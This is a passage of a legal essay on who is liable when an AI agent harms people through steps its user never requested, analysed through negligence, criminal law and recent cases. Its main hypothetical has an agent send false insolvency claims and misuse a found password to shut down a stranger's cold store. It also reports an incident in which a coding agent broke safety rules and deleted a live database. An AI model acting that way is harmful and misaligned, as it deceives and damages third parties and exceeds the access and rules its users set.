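# When a User Is the Legal Cause of Harm an AI Agent Chose to Do

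## The question, a worked example and the legal terms

An AI agent is software that takes a goal, plans its own steps towards it and acts through tools such as email, web browsers and computer code. Companies and individuals now give agents tasks they once did themselves or gave to staff. Sometimes an agent harms somebody by taking a step nobody asked for, and the person who set the goal learns of it afterwards. That person may then be held responsible under tort law, which lets an injured party recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, or under criminal law, which lets the state punish. Under both, causing harm means more than starting the chain of events that led to it. Lawyers disagree about how much more is required when software chose the steps in between.

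Courts have decided very few cases of this kind, so the argument relies mostly on older rules. In the United States, state judges made most of these rules, and the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, condenses them in its Restatements. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* covers accidental injury and property damage. The fullest recent guide for England and Wales is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement that a team of barristers drafted for an industry-led group. It does not bind courts or cover deliberate harm or criminal law. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the public body that reviews English law, lists causation, the mental element and the choice of who might be liable under separate headings. These issues are easy to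 confuse with one another, which causes much of the confusion about agents.

### How a goal becomes a series of steps

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as software that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished the task or needs something from a person. An agent has four parts: a trained model, which produces the plan; a harness of instructions and guardrails around the model; tools, such as an email account or an expenses system; and an environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can reach. Given the receipts from a business trip, such an agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may propose fetching the company's expenses policy and trying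 again, though the user specified none of these steps.

That trait comes close to defining the product. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, including only those that could work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on their own and handle under-specified requests. They also note that a chatbot's bad output usually does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm with no human decision in between. That difference bears directly on causation. They add that words such as "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention. The caution is worth keeping in a legal setting, where choosing normally implies a mind.

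Users leave gaps in their instructions because spelling out every scenario in advance would be impractical, as Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, and would defeat the purpose of delegating. The software fills these gaps with unspecified acts, which are steps the user neither ordered nor described. Most of them are harmless and welcome.

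The user also may not see a step before it happens. Many products can ask for approval at each step, but people tire of answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of these requests, and that since August 2026 an automated check has replaced them by default on most of the product's subscription plans. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that even under the older default, newcomers switched on full automatic approval in about a fifth of sessions and experienced users in more than two fifths. By contrast, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends for most tasks a mode in which the software pauses before it uses the internet or leaves its assigned workspace. An agent may also hand parts of a job to subagents, copies that work in parallel,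 which leaves no single sequence of actions to follow.

### Dana's invoice

Dana, a wholesaler, tells an agent to get a customer's unpaid invoice paid by Friday. She gives it access to her email and files and goes back to work. The agent writes to the customer's own clients without being asked and tells them, falsely, that the customer is insolvent. It then finds an old password in Dana's files, uses it to enter the customer's building-control account and switches off a cold store. Stock worth $80,000 spoils. The false message and the shutdown are both unspecified acts, and Dana foresaw neither.

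Dana is the user, the person or firm that gives the agent its goal. The developer, or maker, is the firm that trained the model or built the agent, here the company that sold Dana the software. A deployer is a firm that makes an agent available to its staff or customers. If Dana's company had given the agent to ten salespeople, the company would be the deployer and the salesperson who typed the instruction would be the user. Supply chains are usually longer. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, separates data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications built on them, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Contracts allocate much of the risk among those in the chain. But the customer with the spoiled stock is not a party to Dana's software licence, so nothing in it can take away a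 claim against her.

The word "agent" can also cause confusion because it had a legal meaning before it had a computing one. In the law of agency, an agent is a person whom somebody else has authorised to act on their behalf and who has agreed to do so. Calling that person a representative keeps the two meanings apart. If Dana hired a debt collector to negotiate with the customer, the collector would be her representative, while the software is her agent only in the computing sense. Gabison and Xian stress that this agreement is missing when the agent is software. Calling a product an agent therefore does not by itself create the legal relationship.

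Dana's natural reply to any claim is the autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because the agent acted on its own. She will say that she asked for a payment and the program broke into a cold store. Whether this defence works depends on which part of the claim she uses it against.

### The claim in negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing harm through carelessness. Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials, divides it into duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm. Other authorities divide it into four elements. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court treated causation as a single element, which requires a causal link between the breach and the injury.

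Of the harms in Dana's case, the spoiled stock fits negligence best because it is damage to property. A false statement that injures a reputation falls under defamation, where much depends on who published it. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's opinion that businesses that deploy AI to publish content will most likely be liable as commercial publishers. Dana deployed her agent to collect a debt, and a court might hesitate to call her the publisher of an email she never read, even though it was sent from her account.

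A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care towards the person who suffered the harm. Dana owes one to the customer if the law required her to consider the customer's property at all. Under section 7 of the Restatement, reprinted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has this duty. Some states require more, and Arizona declined in *Quiroz* to adopt the Restatement's approach. The English rule goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates it for agents as a requirement that people take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to those whom their actions closely affect. The debtor is among the people a debt-collecting agent affects most closely. Dana will probably lose on this element.

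Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Dana breached her duty if, for example, a sensible wholesaler would have kept the file of old passwords away from the agent. The customer's lawyers would look at Dana's choice of this product for this job, the bare instruction with a deadline attached, the access she granted, the settings she left unchanged, and the days on which she did not check. Gabison and Xian sort such complaints into negligent selection and negligent supervision, and say that the supervision due depends on the stakes. An agent that orders building materials for a public library needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. Dana's errand looks like routine paperwork, which helps her, but the breadth of the access she gave the agent does not. Anthropic encourages its customers to think carefully about which tools and data they provide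 to an agent, and moving one folder out of reach takes a few minutes. If she had granted access only to the invoice and the correspondence about it, the accusation of carelessness would be much weaker.

Under the usual "but for" test, something is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Without Dana's instruction, the agent would not have run, nobody would have used the password and the cold store would have stayed on, so her instruction is almost certainly a factual cause. The autonomy defence does not change that, because it concerns how the harm came about, and the test depends only on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

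The customer must also prove that the careless part of Dana's conduct was itself a but-for cause. Under the test in Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, it was if the loss would not have occurred had she done what a reasonable person would have done. If she was careless in sharing the password, this is easy to show, because there would have been no login without it. If she was careless in wording her instructions, it is harder, because the customer must show that the agent would have stayed within bounds had she added "contact nobody except the customer". Gabison and Xian note that these systems may behave differently on repeated trials of the same prompt, so rerunning the agent with the new wording would yield something like a probability. That may be enough in a civil case, where the customer need only show what was more likely than not. If she was careless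 in running the agent without approval prompts, Dana could argue that a prompt would have changed nothing, since only 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's test stopped a plainly dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. The customer would answer that a reasonable user reads what she approves.

English lawyers also expect difficulty with causation. The Law Gazette reported the Taskforce's warning that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants cannot prove causation because an autonomous system made the decision. Whittaker mentions an alternative test, which is whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage even if her conduct was not by itself the but-for cause. The gap is narrow in Dana's case because her instruction started the chain of events and the login record will show which password the agent used.

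However, factual causes go back indefinitely. Owen (2009) cites a line that the torts scholar William Prosser adapted from *Paradise Lost*, in which Eve's trespass "was cause of all our woe". The employee who first gave Dana the password is also a factual cause of the spoiled stock, as is whoever connected the cold store to the internet. Courts need a further test to decide which factual causes count in law.

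A proximate cause is a factual cause closely enough connected to the harm for the law to impose liability. Dana's instruction is a proximate cause if the loss of the stock is closely enough connected to what was careless about her conduct. "Legal cause" means the same thing, and the Restatement's preferred term is "scope of liability". Proximate cause depends mainly on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind. In Dana's case, the question is whether a reasonable wholesaler would have expected an agent with access to her files to interfere with a debtor's property. Under the test in the Lewis & Clark handout, the harm must be "of the same general type" as the foreseeable harm, so Dana need not have foreseen that it would involve a cold store.

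Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends on how broadly one describes its type. The same act sounds foreseeable when described as "an agent with too much access misuses it to press a debtor", but not as "an agent thaws a customer's stock through the building controls". Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts should use the broad description, since otherwise companies and users could always plead that nobody foresaw the particular failure. *Acting with AI* (2026) agrees that this helps to establish a duty, but not that it settles how to divide fault among several parties, and warns that proximate cause may become a fiction that courts apply after the event. The Taskforce takes a middle position. Its statement, as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), expects developers and deployers to be liable for an AI system's autonomous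 acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", which leaves open how broadly to describe the kind. According to the summary in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

An intervening act is an act or event that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The agent's login is one on any ordinary reading, since it came after Dana's instruction and before the stock spoiled. Most intervening acts do not relieve the earlier actor of liability. One that does is called a superseding cause, or in English law a *novus actus interveniens*. If the login were a superseding cause, Dana would owe nothing for the stock, and the autonomy defence is mainly an argument that it was.

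The last element is damage, a loss that the law compensates, and the 80,000 dollars of stock clearly qualifies. The compensation may be reduced because the customer had left an old password working. Contributory negligence is a partial defence based on the claimant's own carelessness, and Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce as seeing no reason in principle why it should not apply to harm from AI.

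So Dana has little to contest on duty, damage or whether her instruction was a factual cause of the harm. Her defense would focus on breach and proximate cause.

### The same facts as a crime

A prosecutor would have to prove a different set of elements. A typical crime of harm requires conduct the law forbids, a causal link between that conduct and the result, and mens rea, the mental state the crime requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Dana would have the mens rea for damaging property if she had wanted the stock to spoil.

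In England, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 punishes anyone who intentionally or recklessly destroys or damages another's property without lawful excuse. All Dana did was type an instruction and open her files, so whether she "damaged" anything depends on whether the agent's act counts as hers. As in tort, causation has a factual part, which the prosecutor can prove as easily as the customer could, and a legal part, which is open to the same dispute.

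On these facts, the prosecution would probably fail to prove the required mental state, even if it proved causation. Recklessness in English criminal law requires that Dana was aware of a risk and unreasonably took it, but she wanted a payment, and it seems never to have occurred to her that the agent might touch the customer's refrigeration. A charge of unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same problem, since she would have to have known that the access was unauthorised, and she didn't know about any access. Some crimes require only negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the formula under which carelessness becomes criminal when it shows "disregard for the life and safety of others", but English courts use it mainly for manslaughter, which doesn't apply here because nobody died.

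If the same agent had broken into another debtor's account the month before, and Dana had read about it in the log, dismissed it and given the agent the new invoice, her awareness of the risk would be easy to prove. Whether she ended up with a criminal record would then depend on whose act the later break-in was.

### One's own wrong and somebody else's

So far, the case against Dana has been that she caused harm by doing something wrong. A person can also be liable without having done anything wrong. Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of the relationship between the two. If Dana's clerk had switched off the cold store while chasing the invoice, her business might have to pay, however carefully she had hired and trained him. Gabison and Xian call liability for careless hiring and supervision primary and vicarious liability secondary, and the two require different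 proof. To recover for careless supervision, the customer must show that Dana's own lapse was a proximate cause of the loss. To recover vicariously, the customer must show that the clerk committed a wrong, that the wrong was sufficiently connected with his job and that it caused the loss, but need not show that Dana's own conduct caused it.

Strict liability does not depend on anyone's carelessness or intention. Dana would be strictly liable if the customer could recover the 80,000 dollars by proving only that Dana's agent switched off the store and that this caused the loss. The customer would not have to prove that Dana or a clerk was at fault.

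Much writing on agents conflates these grounds. The claim that Dana should pay because she set the agent going is about her own causal role. The claim that she should pay because it was working for her is about their relationship, and could be true even if her instruction was entirely prudent.

There are four positions on who should bear the loss. Under the first, the agent is the user's instrument, so the login was Dana's own act as much as if she had typed the password herself. Criminal law has a parallel rule, innocent agency, under which a person who commits a crime through someone not responsible for it is treated as having committed it personally. Under the second, users are liable only for risks they carelessly created, so Dana pays for the stock only if its loss was among the dangers that made her conduct careless. Lawyers call this the scope-of-risk test. Under the third, which Lior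 and *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* both explore, the law treats the agent like an employee, and Dana may have to pay for what it did on her errand even though she was not careless. Under the fourth, which *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for where a defective design produced the harm, the developer pays for the spoiled stock because it built an agent capable of treating a stranger's cold store as a means of collecting a debt.

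## The view that the agent is the user's instrument

The law attributes acts only to persons, which include human beings and companies but not computer programs, so nobody can sue an agent or put it on trial. If an agent logs in to a stranger's account, the login must be some person's act or nobody's. On the instrument view, it is the user's act. Dana used software to pay a bill, so on this view whatever the software did along the way is something she did with it.

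Much of the view's appeal comes from comparing agents to ordinary tools. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a man had hidden a spring gun in his walled garden to protect his tulips, and a youth set it off when he climbed in after a stray peahen. The court held the owner liable, although he was not there, did not know the youth and had left a trip wire to determine when the gun would fire, and nobody treated the gun as a participant. An agent can do far more than a spring gun, but supporters of the instrument view regard that as a difference of degree, since people built the agent, another person set it going, and no other person intervened before the harm.

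Another argument for this view concerns incentives. If Dana had broken into the building controls herself, she would owe the customer for the stock. If her clerk had done it, her business might owe the same. If she escaped liability because software had chosen the steps, she could reduce her legal risk by replacing the clerk with an agent, and reduce it further by giving vaguer instructions to a more autonomous product. The customer would have no say in these choices, and because an agent owns nothing, he could collect only from the developer, if from anyone.

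### Crimes committed through the innocent

Criminal courts dealt with a similar problem long before computers. If a poisoner gives an unsuspecting servant a poisoned drink to serve, the servant commits no crime by serving it. Under the rule of innocent agency, the servant's act counts as the poisoner's own.

*R v Michael* (1840) is the most useful case here because the death did not happen as the defendant planned. Catherine Michael wanted her nine-month-old son dead. She gave his nurse about an ounce of laudanum, an opium preparation, called it medicine and told her to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought he did not need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael argued that this child had caused the death, but she lost. Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867* summarises the ruling as treating her as though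 she had administered the poison herself.

The child did something Michael had neither ordered nor planned, which is about as close as the old law reports come to an unspecified act. So surprise alone does not free the person who set events going from liability. Lawyers also read *Michael* as holding that a small child's act does not break the chain of causation, which leads to the same result. An older decision, *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), went further. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, suspecting nothing, gave it to their daughter, who died. The court held him guilty of murdering the daughter, whom he had not meant to harm.

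But both of these defendants wanted to kill somebody, whereas Dana wanted a bank transfer. The intermediary changed how the death came about in one case and who died in the other, but each time the result was still a death.

American codes state the rule in general terms. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, an American Law Institute template that many states have drawn on, a defendant is accountable for the conduct of an "innocent or irresponsible person" whom he causes to act. Read literally, this does not cover Dana's case, because an agent is not a person, as the instrument view itself holds. The federal provision, 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), fits better. It applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he had done it directly, and its wording does not require that a person do the act. A prosecutor in a state that follows the Model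 Penal Code could also argue, without any special rule, that someone who uses a tool acts directly, as a burglar does with a crowbar. That argument depends on whether software that picks its own target is enough like a crowbar, which is disputed.

Both provisions attribute the intermediary's conduct to the defendant, but the defendant must have a guilty mind himself, because an innocent intermediary has none to attribute. The Model Penal Code requires him to have "the kind of culpability that is sufficient" for the offence, and the federal provision requires him to act wilfully. If Catherine Michael had honestly mistaken the laudanum for cough syrup, her instruction would still have led to the baby's death, but she would not have been a murderer.

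On this view, innocent agency, or something like it, might make the login Dana's act, but she would still lack the knowledge or intention that a serious charge requires. A prosecutor also could not establish the crime by combining Dana's instruction with the plan in the agent's logs to pressure the customer, because if the software is a mere instrument, its logs do not record anybody's intentions.

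### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied the instrument view to an agent. It did so only in interpreting one verb in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered how the CFAA applies to agents.

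Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant is an agent that can browse and buy products through a user's Amazon account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts Amazon's allegation that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. A district court thought Amazon's objection decisive even though the account holders had agreed to the access, and on 9 March 2026 it granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case.

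On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set that order aside because it concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity or the Assistant, accesses Amazon.com. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the judges found that Perplexity does not itself communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges also ruled out the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which they read as covering only persons, and they held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, considers the court's conclusion right technically as well as legally.

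A lawyer suing Dana would cite that passage, because if the Assistant's visits to Amazon are the user's visits, the agent's entry into the building-control account looks like Dana's entry. However, Perplexity's users had told the Assistant to shop on Amazon, and it used their own accounts to do so. The judges had to decide whether access the user had plainly asked for was the user's act or the maker's, so they did not need to address who is responsible for an act the user never specified.

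The judges also limited their ruling, writing that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and were not addressing whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". A claim for spoiled stock would be one of the questions they left undecided. The appeal concerned only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify the injunction, and the judges sent the case back to the district court.

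The judges relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using agents. But in comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for those people. If the maker isn't liable because the user did the accessing, a website that objects may pursue the user instead, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman also expects the ruling to encourage closer scrutiny of what makers do to help their users, with enough help, though how much is still undefined, making the maker the legally relevant actor.

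### A chatbot and a trading program

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued the reverse of the instrument view and lost. After his grandmother died, a man asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy his ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. When he sued for the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, called that "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. It awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

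The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that had only given a wrong answer to a question. Lawyers cite it because the tribunal rejected the autonomy defence so bluntly. But attributing the chatbot's words to Air Canada was not enough to make the airline liable. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal also had to find that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

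In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a program's user could be taken to know. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange using a program that set its prices automatically. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's market data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had known it, which could have made the contracts void. No human at B2C2 knew of any mistake when the trades went through. The majority looked instead to what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, and Quoine lost.

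The judges took a careful version of the instrument view. They attributed the trades to B2C2 and looked to the programmer for the state of mind behind them. They could do so because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same outputs, and because the programmer had chosen the fallback price that caused the dispute. The trial judge left open what the law should be for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

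Dana's agent has no equivalent of that programmer. The developer's engineers trained a model to solve problems in general and had never heard of her customer. Dana typed one instruction. Gabison and Xian point out that the same prompt may produce different behaviour on different runs, which sharpens the contrast. But even if the instruction led to the same break-in every time, no one would have decided beforehand that an unpaid invoice called for switching off a cold store. A court that looked back for the relevant knowledge would not find it in either the engineers or Dana.

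### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code from 1 January 2026, barring the autonomy defence. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The legislators rejected autonomy as an excuse without denying that software can be autonomous. The definition of artificial intelligence in the California Legislature's *AB 316* refers to a system's "level of autonomy".

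The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, seems to have been thinking chiefly of chatbot companies. In her office's press release, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. But the word "used" also covers a wholesaler who uses an agent to deal with an unpaid invoice.

The section still allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence.

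These two halves are hard to reconcile. Dana's best argument, that the break-in was an unforeseeable intervening act, concerns both what the software did autonomously, which the section bars, and causation and foreseeability, which it permits. The most sensible reading is probably that she may not offer the software's autonomy as a reason in itself, but may use the same expert and logs as before to prove that a reasonable wholesaler would not have expected anything of the kind. On that reading, a defendant whose only argument is "the AI did it" loses, but one with real evidence that the harm was freakish could still make nearly all of her case. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted, which seems right.

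AB 316 supports the instrument view less than its reputation might suggest, because it does not turn an agent's acts into the user's acts. The customer must still prove every element of his claim, and Dana may still argue that the developer shares the fault, but not that the agent does. AB 316 also refers only to harm to a plaintiff, so a prosecutor cannot rely on it.

### The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission

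Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he gave the plainest official statement so far of the instrument view. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that he objected to language that treats agents as if they were people, which he thought served to shield companies from liability. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, people do not ask what to do about the tool. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he also claimed that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, the logs showed it had been following someone's orders.

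If that were always true, unspecified acts would hardly exist. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a counterexample. In April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

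The case closely resembles Dana's file of old passwords. Ferguson's remark covers a tool that follows instructions, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a tool does something it was told not to do. Brinsa replies that the agent never exceeded its access, so people still gave it the power to do damage. That is a good reason to blame whoever left the token within its reach, but the argument is about careless access and would be just as strong if nobody considered the deletion PocketOS's own act.

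It is also unclear whom Ferguson meant to hold responsible. Hennis notes that Reuters took his remarks to be about developers who instruct agents, though the logic applies to anyone who gives an instruction. When an AI company runs its own agents, the developer is also the user. OpenAI was running its own agents in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Zweifel-Keegan attributes the new official interest in liability to that incident. Ferguson's earlier record suggests that he would not blame a maker just for supplying the tool. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing software could generate fake consumer reviews, and in 2025, under his chairmanship, the agency set the order aside.

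The remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and are not based on any rule, statute or court decision. Others doubt that existing law goes as far as Ferguson implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts think US law may not cover rogue agents. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose Senate testimony Zweifel-Keegan summarises, accepts that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but argues that hacking laws are poorly suited to such actions because those laws require a person to access a computer intentionally.

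### What attribution does for the claim against Dana

Suppose a court accepts the instrument view and treats both the login and the shutdown as Dana's acts. The customer would prefer to sue for an intentional tort, because he would not have to prove carelessness. The most likely claim is trespass to chattels, which is interference with another person's goods. In American law it requires intention, meaning that the defendant wanted the interference or was substantially certain that it would follow. Someone who takes a stranger's coat from a restaurant, believing it to be his own, is liable even though he meant no harm, because he meant to take that coat. Dana did not mean to touch anything in the customer's building, and treating the shutdown as her act does not change what she meant.

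On a strong reading of the instrument view, a court deciding a negligence claim judges Dana as though she had typed the password and switched off the refrigeration herself. No reasonable person collects a debt that way, so she was careless by definition, however sensibly she had chosen the product and restricted its access. This amounts to strict liability. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not go that far, since it asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and AB 316 does not require the strong reading either.

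On a weaker reading, the court looks only at Dana's own conduct and asks the usual questions about breach and proximate cause. This reading is much easier to defend, but calling the agent an "instrument" then adds only that the agent is not a defendant, which nobody in the case doubted.

The premise that software is not a person cannot settle which reading is correct, because the law does not always hold people liable for harm done by things that are not persons. In *Hammack v White* (1862), a man was trying out a horse he had just bought when it bolted and killed a pedestrian in a London street. The court refused to hold him liable without evidence that he had been careless, even though he owned the horse and had taken it out, and nobody else was to blame. The gardener who owned the spring gun had to pay because he had set it to injure whoever came in. Dana is more like the rider, unless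 an agent with a file of passwords is so dangerous that its user should pay whether or not she was careless. Some lawyers would favour that rule, but they need to argue for it on policy grounds, because it does not follow from the fact that a program cannot be sued.

The instrument view is strongest when the user wants the harm. If Dana had told the agent to hurt the customer's business by any means it could find until he paid, she still would not have known about a cold store, and the agent would still have chosen the method. But the spoiled stock would be the kind of loss she wanted. Like Catherine Michael, she would have got her result in a way she had not planned, and leaving the method to the agent would not protect her. The customer could sue her for an intentional tort, and a prosecutor could make a serious case for criminal damage.

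Attribution also matters a great deal where the law requires little or no fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had to compensate a barrister named Artemus Jones for a humorous sketch about a churchwarden of that name, although the writer and the editor said they had never heard of him and thought the character was invented. A publisher in England can defame somebody without intending to. If a court treats the false message about the customer's insolvency as Dana's own publication, her lack of intent will not help her much. American courts generally require at least negligence about whether the statement was true, so attribution alone would do less to establish liability there.

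With the spoiled stock, the customer cannot avoid the question of fault in either country, and has to show that Dana herself was careless.

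## The view that users answer only for risks they carelessly created

Some lawyers think the customer should have to show exactly this. They think agents need no special rule, because ordinary negligence law already limits liability correctly. Under that law, Dana pays for the stock only if its loss was among the dangers that made her delegation careless.

According to Abungu (2026) in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Herbosch holds that a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen that category of harm. On this view, the law needs adjusting in places but not replacing. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises scholars who regard AI as too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules to handle.

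The best argument for this view is about fairness. Blaming Dana for the spoiled stock implies that she could have prevented it by acting differently. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, observes that in one sense a person could have prevented an injury even if nobody could have foreseen it. But that justifies holding her responsible only if she knew, or should have known, that acting differently would have made the injury less likely. Perhaps Dana should have known that about the password file. But if no sensible wholesaler would have seen any danger in it, she had no real opportunity to avoid the loss.

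A negligence rule also takes a user's care into account, unlike the strong reading of the instrument view. If a competitor of Dana's had kept the same agent away from old passwords and it still found a way into a customer's systems, the competitor would have a good defence, while Dana has a poor one. An economist might object that incentives alone cannot justify the rule, since users who had to pay for every accident would still take any precaution that cost less than the accidents it prevented. The case for negligence rests mainly on the idea that a user who took proper care has not wronged anybody.

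### The risks that made the conduct careless

The American version of this limit is in section 29 of the Restatement, reprinted by Open Casebook, which confines liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Zipursky repeats the standard illustration, in which a father gives his child a loaded gun and she drops it on somebody's foot. The father was careless, and the injury would not have happened if he had kept the gun from her. But he was careless because she might fire it, and an unloaded gun would have hurt just as much when dropped, so he is not liable for the injury.

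The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose Dana's agent had emailed the customer the whole folder where she keeps her old passwords, and the attachment was so large that it crashed his mail server. Dana may have been careless to leave the folder within the agent's reach, because somebody might use the passwords, and the server would not have crashed if she hadn't left it there. But a folder of holiday photographs of the same size would also have crashed the server.

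Zipursky points out that the gun example shows how the scope-of-risk test differs from a plain test of foreseeability, since anyone can foresee that a child may drop something heavy. The Restatement's drafters accept that the two tests overlap but consider theirs clearer, because people who speak of foreseeability often don't specify what someone had to foresee, or when. American courts often explain proximate cause in either way, as the Supreme Court noted in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*. The Court added that the purpose of proximate cause is to exclude results that are "mere fortuity".

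Under section 29, the judge first considers all the harms that could have led a jury to call the conduct careless, then checks whether the harm that happened is among them. Dana's liability therefore depends largely on which careless act the customer proves. If it was leaving passwords within reach, the harms that made it careless include damage done inside other people's accounts, which easily covers the harm involving the cold store. If it was the curt instruction with a Friday deadline, the obvious dangers are harassment and misleading messages, which cover the false report of insolvency but probably not the cold store. A competent lawyer for the customer would therefore build the case around the passwords.

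The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the test in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) and abandoned the label "proximate cause" (Sloven 2015). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard near a road. Weeks later a storm blew one of them onto the road, and a driver swerved and was hurt. The court thought a jury could find that such an accident was among the risks of leaving large, light objects unsecured near traffic, even though the couple had not expected the storm.

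Zipursky complains that the test's drafters never properly explain why liability should stop at the risks that made the conduct careless. He cites the legal theorists Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore, who argue that if somebody must bear an unexpected loss, it is fairer to choose the careless person than the blameless one. The customer could make the same argument against Dana. The usual answer is that blame should be proportional to fault, and the best-known statement of that answer comes from a case about an oil spill.

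### The kind of harm and the route to it

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later it caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. They were still liable under the English rule of the time, which made a careless person pay for every direct consequence.

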